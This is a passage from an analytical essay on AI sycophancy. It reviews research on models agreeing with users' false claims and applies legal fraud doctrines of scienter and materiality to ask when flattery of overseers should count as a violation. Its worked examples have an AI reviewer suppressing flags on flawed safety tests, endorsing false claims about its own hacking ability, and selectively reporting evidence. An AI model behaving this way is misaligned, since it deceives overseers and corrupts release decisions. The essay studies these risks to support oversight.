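That reading has two problems, though. First, without steering, the model almost never agreed falsely on the simple questions, so the researchers apparently supplied the texts used as examples of false agreement. A model that registers the error when it reads "18 − 12 = 5" is not necessarily registering an error in something it chose to say. Second, the comparison was with claims that the model would have endorsed anyway. A persuaded model would also show a difference there, because it has new information that conflicts with what it learned in training. A better comparison would be between false agreement with a user and false agreement with a reliable textbook. If the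 same direction appeared in both, it would mark a conflict with the model's training rather than insincerity. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the link to honesty and deception open.

### Whether the right answer forms first

If a system conceals the right answer, one might expect to find that answer inside the model before it gives the false one. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for it. They gave seven fairly small language models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, each opening with the user claiming to believe one of the three wrong options. On average, the models picked the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

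Wang and colleagues included questions that the models got wrong anyway, so the average doesn't measure how often the models contradicted their own knowledge. A model that guessed at random among four options would pick the user's choice a quarter of the time, even without sycophancy. All seven models are also old and small by current standards, so the rate is weak evidence about the systems developers work with now.

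Wang and colleagues found more useful evidence inside Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they applied the model's final output step early to see which option it would have chosen if processing had stopped there. No option had a clear lead in the first ten layers. From around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, but the wrong answer pulled ahead if the user had given a wrong opinion. In that second case, the right answer never gained a strong lead.

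Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But an override suggests that the model reached the right answer and then replaced it, and their own measurements suggest that the model never reached it. That fits persuasion or indifference better than concealment. (The method isn't conclusive, since it would miss a right answer stored in a form that the output step can't read.)

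They also transplanted activity from a run without an opinion into a run with one, which cut false agreement in Llama by 36%. The reverse transplant raised it to 47%. They meant this to show that activity in the late layers causes the behavior. However, they transplanted the activity at layer 32, the model's last, which is close to swapping the answers themselves.

Another of their results bears on indifference. Falcon 7B, which its makers released without training it on people's approval, was among the most agreeable models in the study. When users described their expertise, it sided with them in 88–91% of cases. A model that was never trained to please anyone can still repeat an answer because it appears in the prompt. That looks more like copying than flattery, and in a model this weak it probably doesn't involve weighing evidence either.

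### Credible sources and hidden audiences

Persuasion and flattery make different predictions. A system that responds to evidence should defer more to a textbook than to a user, and should give the same answer whoever is going to read it. A system that wants the user's approval should do neither. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested both predictions on four commercial models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6). (Itai Shapira also worked on the analysis of how training on approval amplifies sycophancy.)

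In the experiment, each model received difficult multiple-choice questions that it had previously answered correctly, now with a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. Only the source of the endorsement varied: the user, an unnamed acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts, or a lookup tool that the model itself called. The models followed the credible sources far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy rate for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor.

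Models still adopted an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance. In the older study by Wang and colleagues, "I believe" likewise produced 13.6% more false agreement on average than "they believe" for people with similar credentials. Part of this gap could be reasonable, because a secondhand report is slightly weaker evidence than a direct one. But the gap is the part of the behavior that persuasion explains least well.

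In the audience test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the output. They also added a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the response, so a model had to consider the audience to score well.

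This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a model has the right answer and hides it from the user. But in both conditions the models were told that their score depended only on factual correctness, not on the user's approval, which may have removed some of the motive for flattery before the comparison began. A habit built in by training might also persist when nobody is watching. The result is therefore evidence against flattery that a system calculates for its audience, but much weaker evidence against flattery that has become automatic.

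Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism. In two small open models, they identified 1,000 numerical weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. Deference fell and general ability stayed about the same, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even when the correction was right. When the researchers instead searched for the weights behind deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. (Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so a third is substantial but far from complete.)

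The commercial models showed a similar link in a test where half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus is much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also seems to reject many correct suggestions.

None of this conflicts with the finding that false agreement looks different from genuine agreement inside a model. A model can change its answer because of something in the prompt and still carry a trace of the answer it would otherwise have given. The two studies don't establish whether that trace affects what the model says. If it doesn't, the model is more like Frankfurt's bullshitter than a liar.

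### Giving way when unsure

People tend to give in more easily when unsure, and so do language models. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how sure seven models were by asking each question many times, usually 100. If a model always picked the same option, they treated it as certain. They then had the model answer once more, suggested a new wrong option, and asked it to choose between its answer and the suggestion.

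Uncertain models switched more often in nearly every comparison. On economics questions, the average rate was 37.6% when the models were uncertain and 10.1% when they were certain. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, at 77.2% and 7.0%. GPT-5.4's rates were 21.9% and 5.5% on economics questions but almost equal on medical diagnosis, at 18.1% and 16.6%.

Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches from an answer it was certain of, because they reason that uncertainty can't explain the switch. Measures that ignore uncertainty would then overstate sycophancy, though often not by much. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, switched on 52.3% of all diagnosis questions and on 48.9% of those where it had been certain.

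The label is too strong, however. In the main experiment, the user asked the model to consider the new option but didn't endorse it, so there was no stated opinion to flatter. The model may have taken the question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. The study also didn't require the first answer to be correct, and a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times. A switch away from an answer the model was certain of shows that questioning can change the answer, but not that the model still believed it after switching.

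Asking a neutral question once isn't enough to test for scienter. If a system answers 2017 in 60 conversations out of 100, its agreement with a developer who says 2018 could easily come from doubt. If it answers 2017 every time, doubt is a poor explanation, which leaves the question of how much weight the developer's word deserved.

### Do models respond to expertise?

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether authority makes models more likely to agree. Wang and colleagues found that models responded almost the same way to users who presented themselves as beginners and as experts. They report an effect of at most 4.4% for any model, but their full results show a larger gap for Pythia 6.9B, which agreed with 51.3% of beginners' claims and 58.5% of experts'. Guo and colleagues found that authority made models give way more often, and Shapira and colleagues found that credible sources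 had a strong effect.

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Wang et al. and Shapira et al. both tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and these models responded to credible sources in the newer study.

A more likely explanation is that the studies varied different things. In the study by Wang and colleagues, users described their own expertise, with lines such as "As a Novice in High-school Statistics". Guo and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of the user's expertise, but their authoritative prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists rather than to the user. The professors and textbooks in the newest study were also outside sources. So models may discount what users claim about themselves but give weight to opinions that users attribute to others. Discounting users' claims about themselves would make some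 sense because anyone can falsely claim to be a professor, but users can also invent a professor's opinion.

None of these experiments tested how a system responds to a user with real expertise, such as a developer. A system may have other reasons to take a developer's word seriously, such as instructions that identify the speaker as company staff.

### How much agreement the evidence warrants

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a system should move. It starts with the odds that a claim is true, before anyone has endorsed it, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

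odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the developer is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.05 that the paper came out in 2018, which is odds of about 0.053. A developer who mentions the date from memory might be four times as likely to say 2018 if it is correct as if it is wrong. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to about 0.21, a probability of about 0.17. The system should be less sure than before, and might mention its doubt, but it should still say 2017. If the developer is looking at the title page, the ratio might be 20. That raises the odds to about 1.05, a probability of about 0.51, which makes 2018 slightly the better answer. With this starting probability, a ratio below 19 never justifies agreeing.

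The same arithmetic shows why a false answer in these experiments can be a reasonable one. Take a question with ten options and a source that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that its errors fall evenly on the other nine options. It is 81 times as likely to name an option that is correct as one that is not. A model that starts at 0.05 should move to about 0.81 and follow the source. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 9, which takes the model only to 0.32. (In the actual experiment the wrong options were tempting ones, on which errors would cluster, so the true ratios would be lower.)

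The researchers made sure the 90% source was wrong, so a model that follows it ends up with the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available at the time, not by how it turned out. They don't assume that models carry out Bayes' rule, and they cite research showing that models often depart from it.

For scienter, this clears a system that changed its answer for good reasons and identifies agreement that no ordinary remark could justify. If a system is 99% sure the answer is 2017 but agrees that it's 2018 after a developer's casual comment, the comment explains very little of the change. Under Herschell's approach, such weak grounds are evidence that the system never believed what it said. They aren't proof, because the system might just be very gullible, which is not fraud.

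### Knowledge in the four cases

Persuasion is most plausible in the case of the wrong date, because people often know publication dates and the system can't check the paper during the conversation. An overseer could make this explanation less plausible by showing that the system gives 2017 nearly every time, agrees with 2018 when the developer merely asserts it, and goes back to 2017 when it uses the date for something else.

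The developer's authorship is poor evidence of the praised memo's quality, especially when the system can read the whole memo. Learning that the developer wrote it should hardly change a rating of 5 out of 10. There is also little reason to extend the findings on factual agreement to praise. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that overly positive feedback shares a mechanism with factual deference, and Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer praise separately from agreement. The remaining explanations are concealment and indifference, unless the system has only switched to a more lenient scale. Nobody has yet run the hidden-audience test on praise, which would be a fairly easy way to find out more.

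The system makes two claims about the flawed safety test, and its state of mind may differ between them. The first is that the test proves the model safe. The developer may know things about this that the system doesn't, so the system could honestly defer. The second, implied claim is that the system checked the reasoning and found no fatal flaw, and the developer's confidence is no evidence for that. If the system noticed the flaw and left it out, it concealed what it knew. If it endorsed the argument without examining it, it vouched for a check it hadn't made, which comes close to what Herschell meant by recklessness. The developer could much less easily have persuaded the system of this second claim, which is also the one an overseer relies on.

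Scienter is hardest to prove in the self-assessment case. The system has the dangerous ability but may not know that it does. A developer who says that the system can't break into a protected network may have test results to support the claim, and systems learn much of what they can say about themselves from their developers. A likelihood ratio of 20 or more would not be strange here. To show that the system knew better, an overseer would need to find out what it says about the ability when nobody has suggested an answer, and whether it later uses the ability in tasks that call for it.

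## When a flattering answer is material

In the wrong-date case, the system gives a false answer and may well have the correct date, but the answer affects no decision. Fraud law excludes such statements by requiring materiality, which American courts defined mostly in disputes between companies and their shareholders.

In 1969 TSC Industries and National Industries asked TSC's shareholders to approve selling all of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued because the document the companies sent out omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), thought this standard was too low, partly because it would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial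 likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

Under this test, a fact is material if it would carry real weight in the decision or, in the Court's other phrase, significantly alter the "total mix" of information, even if it would not have changed anyone's vote. The missing detail about the chairman was not clearly material, because shareholders could already read in the document that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors.

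The U.S. Supreme Court extended the test to securities fraud in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. Shareholders who sold after the first denial sued when Basic agreed to a merger. Because merger talks often fail, the court said that their materiality depends on both how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. It refused to treat talks as immaterial until the companies agree on a price. It also rejected the idea that denying a fact makes the fact material, since a false statement can be about something insignificant.

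For AI oversight, the test could treat a false answer as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable overseer would consider the truth important in deciding whether to train, test further, release or restrict the system that gave the answer, or another system it is helping to check. As with mergers, a small chance of something terrible can matter more than a large chance of something minor. A 2% chance that a model can break into hospital networks is material to its release, while near certainty that it formats tables badly probably isn't.

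Materiality also depends on what the overseer needed to know at the time, not on how things turned out. *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) recounts Justice Gorsuch's example of a babysitter who lies about her criminal record to get a job and then takes excellent care of the children. Gorsuch used it to argue that harmless lies shouldn't be federal crimes. But most parents would have wanted to know about the record before hiring her. Similarly, an overseer would want to know about a flaw in a safety test even if the model later proved safe.

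### Important subjects and important statements

A statement can be immaterial even when its subject is important. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes a case in which investors sued over an investment bank's claims about its integrity and risk management. The Second Circuit accepted that a bank's reputation matters a great deal, but held that this doesn't make every statement it makes about its integrity material.

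The same goes for AI safety. Few subjects are more important, but no sensible overseer would release a model because it told them, "Your team takes safety very seriously."

A trivial subject can also become important. Suppose the paper in the wrong-date case contains the questions for a safety test, and the developer collected a model's training data up to the end of 2017. Agreeing with the wrong year would then be material. The model can't have learned the answers from a paper published in 2018, but it may have memorized them from one published in 2017, in which case its score may mean very little.

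### What a flattering endorsement does to a release decision

The effect of a particular statement can sometimes be calculated. Suppose that an overseer will release a model if the probability that its safety test is flawed is below 5%. Before anyone reviews the test, that probability is 20%. An honest AI reviewer flags 90% of flawed tests and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. It endorses the rest. (All these numbers are made up.)

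Out of 1,000 such tests, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. The honest reviewer flags 180 of the flawed tests and endorses the other 20. It flags 80 of the sound tests and endorses 720. Of its 740 endorsements, 20 are for flawed tests. The probability of a flaw after an endorsement is therefore 20 ÷ 740, or about 2.7%, which is low enough that the overseer can release the model.

Now suppose the reviewer is sycophantic and suppresses 80% of the flags it would have raised, endorsing those tests instead. It raises only 36 of its 180 correct flags, so it endorses 164 flawed tests. It also raises only 16 of its 80 mistaken flags, so it endorses 784 sound tests. The probability that an endorsed test is flawed is now 164 ÷ 948, or about 17.3%.

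| Out of 1,000 tests | Honest reviewer | Sycophantic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests flagged | 180 | 36 |
| Flawed tests endorsed | 20 | 164 |
| Sound tests flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Sound tests endorsed | 720 | 784 |
| Probability of a flaw after an endorsement | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The starting odds of a flaw are 0.25. An honest endorsement multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11, while a sycophantic one multiplies them by 0.82 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.84. The sycophantic endorsement is therefore almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

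An overseer who takes the endorsement at face value thinks the probability of a flaw is 2.7% and releases the model. The true probability is 17.3%, more than three times the overseer's own limit, and an overseer who knew the reviewer's habits would hold the model back.

The mistake leaves the overseer worse off than having no reviewer. A limit of 5% makes sense for someone who thinks a release based on a flawed test does 19 times as much harm as a release based on a sound one does good. If each good release counts as 1 and each bad one as −19, relying on the honest reviewer produces a net gain of 340 over the 1,000 tests, while relying on the sycophantic reviewer produces a net loss of 2,332. With no reviewer, the overseer would release nothing and end up at zero.

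Much less flattery than this would spoil the decision. With these numbers, suppressing slightly more than 10% of the flags pushes the probability of a flaw past 5%. But the effect depends on which flags are suppressed. If the reviewer suppressed only mistaken flags, also at a rate of 80%, its endorsements would become slightly more reliable, with a 2.5% chance of a flaw.

These figures describe the reviewer's endorsements as a group. In a conversation where it has suppressed a flag, the missing information matters far more. The overseer believes the chance of a flaw is 2.7%, when an honest flag would have put it at 69% (180 of the 260 flagged tests had flaws), so disclosing the flag would substantially alter the total mix of information.

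### Materiality in the four cases

The flaw in the safety test is clearly material. The developer asked for the check to decide whether the new model was safe, and knowing about the flaw would have undermined the main reason to release it.

The wrong date is immaterial as long as nothing depends on it. Under the rule in *Basic*, neither its falsity nor proof that the system knew the right year would make it material.

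The self-assessment is material, though less obviously so. A developer who already believes that the system can't break into a protected network learns little from hearing it agree, and may learn nothing if they also have thorough test results. But the legal test is how important the truth would have been, not how persuasive the false statement was. If the system had said that it could break in, almost any overseer would have stopped and tested the claim, and the system's agreement took the place of that answer.

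Praise for a mediocre design memo is usually immaterial to an overseer. The developer may miss a chance to improve the memo, but ordinary design work has little to do with whether an AI system is safe to release. The praise becomes material if, for example, the memo describes how the company will monitor a new model, and the developer decides because of the praise that nobody else needs to read it.

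### Praise that leads a developer to skip a review

Praise can affect a decision indirectly, by stopping people from looking for a problem. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a lie with this kind of effect in *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017). Divna Maslenjak, a refugee from Bosnia, told American officials that her husband had fled to Serbia to avoid serving in the Bosnian Serb army, but he had been an officer in a brigade that took part in the Srebrenica massacre. When she applied for citizenship, she swore that she had never lied to immigration officials.

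To convict her of obtaining citizenship illegally, the government had to show that her lies played some role in her getting it. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized that a lie can play such a role by throwing investigators "off a trail". In that case, the government must show that the truth would have led reasonable officials to investigate further and that the investigation would predictably have found something that disqualified her. She would still have a complete defense if she had been qualified.

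Both parts fit the monitoring memo. A rating of 5 out of 10 would probably have led a careful developer to ask a colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague might predictably have found the gap in the monitoring. For a red line, though, the first part should be enough to make the praise material. The second part tests causation, so under it the same flattery would count only if the memo happened to have a serious hidden problem, and an overseer needs the warning to find out whether it does.

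Praise can be material even if no reasonable developer would cancel a review because a chatbot liked a memo. Justice Thomas (2016), in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, quotes the rule from the Restatement of Torts. A matter is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular listener attaches importance to it, even if a reasonable person would not. So if the developer tells the system, "I'll skip the review if you think this is excellent", the praise is material however unwise the plan is.

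In *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018), the law professor Mark Gergen argues that American courts made a related mistake when they began requiring a victim's reliance to be reasonable, which lets a fraudster escape by claiming that only a fool would have believed him. Gergen would go back to asking whether the speaker intended the victim to rely on the statement. That would protect an overworked or trusting developer, but it would require evidence of what an AI system intends, which is hard to get. The Restatement's rule is more practical here, because an overseer can see from the transcript whether the developer told the system what depended on its answer.

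### Many small agreements

Some flattery matters only when it accumulates. Accountants have long faced the same problem with small errors in company accounts. Many used a rule of thumb that treated errors below 5% as immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejected relying on that rule alone. It accepted a percentage as a first step, but said that auditors must consider errors both individually and together. Even a small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

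A developer's risk estimate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of releasing a model by multiplying ten factors, such as the chance that someone tries to misuse it and the chance that a filter misses the attempt. Each of the developer's figures is 10% too low, and the system agrees with all of them even though it has better ones. Any one of these errors would turn a true risk of 10% into 9%, which few people would worry about. Together they turn it into about 3.5%, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. An overseer who releases models below a 5% risk would release this one.

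Sycophantic errors tend to favor what the developer hopes is true, so they add up, whereas ordinary mistakes would partly cancel out. An overseer who checks each agreement separately and dismisses it as minor could therefore miss a large error in the result.

The SEC bulletin also treats intent as evidence of materiality, on the grounds that managers who deliberately distort their figures presumably expect investors to care about them. This reasoning applies poorly to AI. A system that has learned to agree may agree about dates as readily as about safety tests, so its flattery is weak evidence of which answers matter.

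### Agreement that the developer would have ignored

Sometimes the developer would have done the same thing without the flattery. The closest legal parallel is *Escobar*. A Massachusetts clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for therapy by staff, most of whom lacked the required licenses. The question was whether the missing licenses were material to the government's decision to pay.

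Justice Thomas wrote that materiality depends on the "likely or actual behavior" of the person who receives the statement. If the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the clinic broke a rule, that is very strong evidence that the rule isn't material. Calling the rule a condition of payment doesn't by itself make it material. The court rejected the government's view that a health contractor would be committing fraud if it secretly used foreign staplers when its contract required American ones.

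By this reasoning, a developer who has knowingly released several models after tests with the same flaw would have trouble claiming that the flaw was material. That may be fair in a dispute between the developer and whoever supplied the reviewer. It would be a poor rule for a red line, which protects people outside the company, because the fewest facts would count as material for the least careful developers. A fact should count as material if a reasonable overseer would want to know it. The developer's past conduct is evidence of what such an overseer would want to know, but it shouldn't settle the question.

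Suppose instead that a developer ignores the system's flattering endorsement of a test because two human auditors have also approved it. The test's flaw is still material, since a report of it would have stopped the release, but the developer didn't rely on the endorsement. The U.S. Supreme Court treated materiality and reliance as separate elements in *Basic*. A shareholder who disbelieved the company's denials of merger talks and sold for unrelated reasons could not claim to have relied on a market price he knew the denials had distorted, however material the talks were.

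### Is all sycophancy toward overseers material?

So far, materiality has excluded the wrong date and most praise of memos. One can argue that it should exclude neither:

1. Overseers base some of their decisions on what a system reports.
2. How much weight a report deserves depends on whether the system tells people what they want to hear.
3. Every sycophantic answer, however trivial, is evidence that it does.
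4. A reasonable overseer would therefore consider any sycophantic answer important.

The safety-test example supports the second step, because the difference between 2.7% and 17.3% came entirely from the reviewer's habits. Similarly, the SEC bulletin suggests that investors would presumably care about a practice that let management adjust every earnings figure, even if each adjustment was small.

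A court has considered almost the same argument about a person. Bryan Mitchell, chief executive of the investment firm MCG Capital, claimed to have an economics degree from Syracuse University, but he had left after three years. When he admitted this in 2002, the firm's shares fell from $11.85 to $8.40 in a day, then recovered within about a month. Shareholders sued, arguing among other things that the integrity of management is always material.

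In *Greenhouse v. MCG Capital Corp.*, Judge Gregory (2004) called Mitchell's conduct indefensible but upheld the dismissal of the case. Any lie raises doubts about the liar's integrity, so if those doubts were enough to make a lie material, every lie would be material, including one about a golf handicap. He wrote that such a rule "simply reads materiality out of the statute". The misrepresented fact itself must be material, and Mitchell's unfinished degree meant little next to his years in banking and the firm's accounts.

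The objection is serious because a red line would depend heavily on materiality. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had won public contracts by lying about where it would buy its supplies. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this could be fraud even if the customer lost no money, and it relied on materiality to separate fraud from everyday misstatements. A red line that doesn't require harm would need materiality as a limit in the same way, and it would lose that limit if every flattering answer counted as material.

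Still, MCG's shareholders were judging a company, and its chief executive's honesty was one consideration among many. An overseer is often judging the AI system itself, so whether its reports can be trusted is one of the main questions. One can also reply to Gregory's point about the misrepresented fact that "I agree" reports the system's own assessment, so even false agreement about a date misrepresents something about the system.

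That reply doesn't go far enough. The system misrepresents its assessment of one date, which is a trivial fact about the system. The important fact is how often it flatters people about things that matter, and it makes no claim about that when it agrees to a wrong date. An overseer who discovers the false agreement learns something useful, much as investors did when they learned about Mitchell's degree, but only the discovery is material to the decision, not the false date. The third step is also weaker than it looks. The same model can praise people excessively often on moral questions and almost never in chemistry, so flattery about one subject may be poor evidence of flattery about another.

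The answer would be different if the developer asked the system whether it tends to agree with people to please them, and it falsely said no. Its denial would misrepresent the fact the overseer needs to know.

*United States v. Ferguson*, a case about the insurer AIG, offers a middle position. The court agreed that a jury may consider management's involvement in a false statement when it assesses materiality, provided that the misstated fact isn't plainly immaterial. Applied to AI, a pattern of flattery could make a borderline case material, such as praise for a memo that has some bearing on safety, but it could not make the wrong date material. This seems about right, because it lets overseers consider a system's habits without making every compliment a potential breach.

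## How much sycophancy damages oversight

An act can cross a red line without causing an actual loss, but governments are unlikely to ban something in all circumstances unless it can do serious damage. Sycophancy can damage oversight by making overseers believe something false. It can also do damage when nobody believes it, because overseers who have learned to ignore a flattering system miss what an honest one would have told them.

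### Why a yes-man's report is worth so little

Economists have studied this loss in companies, where the flatterers are employees. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgment. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and an employee can get a better estimate by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward hard work only by paying the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

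Rewarding an employee for coming close to the boss's estimate works as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, because the best strategy is then to get as close to the truth as possible. Once the employee can find out the boss's opinion, learning that opinion is rewarded more than studying the problem.

Suppose a developer wants to know what percentage of harmful requests gets past a filter. In this made-up example, the developer's own estimate is typically off by 2 percentage points, while that of an assistant who studies the filter is typically off by about 1. If the errors are independent and the assistant is honest, the best weighted average of the two estimates is typically off by about 0.9 points. But if the developer has already announced an estimate and rewards agreement, the assistant gets the most reward by repeating it. The developer's estimate is then still typically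 off by 2 points, and the developer is probably more confident in it.

Training on human approval resembles this arrangement when raters can't check an answer and have to score it against their own opinion. The resemblance is weaker for arithmetic or code, where a developer can reward correct answers directly. Under the model, sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions that nobody can check. This fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised people far more on moral questions than on chemistry.

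Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and truthful reports. In theory, then, rewards can be designed to avoid the loss, but simply rewarding approval does not avoid it.

Hanson also recommends that a boss hide their opinion until the last possible moment. With an AI system, that means using a neutral prompt. Yet Hanson observes that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests this is partly because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A safety team under pressure to approve a release might likewise be tempted to reveal its opinion to an AI reviewer, since the reviewer's endorsement would look good in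 a report to executives.

### Discounting a known flatterer

An overseer who knows that a system flatters can try to correct for it. This is easy if the flattery is perfectly regular. If a system always adds 2 points to its rating of a memo, the overseer can subtract 2.

Irregular flattery is much harder to undo. Suppose the developer with the filter keeps quiet, but the assistant picks up a hint of the developer's estimate that is typically off by 1 point. The assistant can best please the developer by giving five-sixths of the weight to the hint and one-sixth to its own finding. A developer who knows this formula can reverse it. This removes the bias but multiplies the error in the hint by five, so the recovered finding is typically off by about 5 points. Combining it with the developer's own estimate reduces the developer's error only from 2 points to about 1.9, whereas an honest report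 would have reduced it to 0.9.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who wants to know whether a claim is true. In each round, the user says which way they lean and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. At a set rate, the chatbot instead reports evidence that supports the user's stated view, inventing it if necessary.

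An honest report that supports the user multiplies the odds in favor of their view by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If the user knows the chatbot flatters 80% of the time, it will support them 92% of the time when they are right and 88% of the time when they are wrong, so its support multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. To go from even odds to 99% confidence, a user needs 12 supporting reports from an honest chatbot and more than 100 from this one. A report that contradicts the user is still as reliable as an honest chatbot's, like the flags the sycophantic reviewer raised in the safety-test calculation, but this chatbot contradicts the user in only about one round in ten.

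Chandra and colleagues compared simulated users who assumed the chatbot was honest with "informed" ones who suspected flattery and estimated its rate as they went along. They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each rate of flattery, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false.

Informed users ended up deluded much less often than trusting ones. But when the chatbot flattered 10% to 50% of the time, they were still deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates they were misled less, because they noticed the flattery and stopped listening, but they also learned little about the truth.

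Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could report only true evidence but chose which evidence to report. It misled informed users more often than the chatbot that made things up, probably because selection is harder to notice. An overseer may therefore find half-truths harder to correct for than plain falsehoods. For example, a system might praise a safety test's large sample and leave out its flaw. However, the remaining effects on informed users were sometimes small, and the simulated users had no source of information except the chatbot.

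Developers can do better than these simulated users, because they can measure how often a system flatters before they rely on it. But they would have to measure each subject separately, because discounting all of the system's answers by the same average amount would lead them to trust its moral judgments too much and its chemistry too little.

### People who don't suspect flattery

Most people don't start out suspecting sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out what happens to a rational person who takes a sycophantic system's evidence at face value.

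Suppose 100 developers each think there is a 70% chance that a filter works. In the model, people voice a view as often as their confidence suggests, so 70 tell the chatbot that the filter works and 30 that it doesn't. The chatbot then gives each developer the sort of evidence they would see if the view they voiced were true. If favorable evidence turns up 60% of the time for a working filter and 40% for a broken one, 54 developers get favorable evidence, and their confidence that the filter works rises to about 78%. The other 46 get unfavorable evidence, and their confidence drops to about 61%. The average stays at 70% whether or not the filter works. If the filter were broken, honest evidence would lower the average to about 68% in one round, and further in later rounds.

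Individual developers can do worse than the average suggests. A developer who keeps stating the same view keeps getting evidence for it and grows more certain, without learning anything about how the system filters that evidence.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "goes up by two", when the actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, chose the sequences:

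| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot hindered people's search for the rule about as much as one told to confirm every guess. People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least had reason to know they were wrong. An overseer who had lost confidence would keep looking, while one whose confidence had risen might stop.

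The experiment has some weaknesses. More people dropped out of the random group than out of any other group before giving a final confidence rating. The stakes were low, the median participant finished in under six minutes, and nobody warned participants about sycophancy.

In another version, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none on choosing sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the added praise didn't obviously make things worse than the chatbot's ordinary behavior. The damage seems to have come from the chatbot's choice of evidence. The sequences it chose fit the rule, so a ban on false statements would not have prevented the damage.

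### Trust in sycophantic systems

Discounting depends on people trusting a flatterer less. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found the reverse. In one of its experiments, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI system. For half of them the system endorsed what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved.

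People who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the system's answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often called the sycophantic systems "objective", "fair" or "honest". The experiment had no neutral system for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people's annoyance at the disapproving one.

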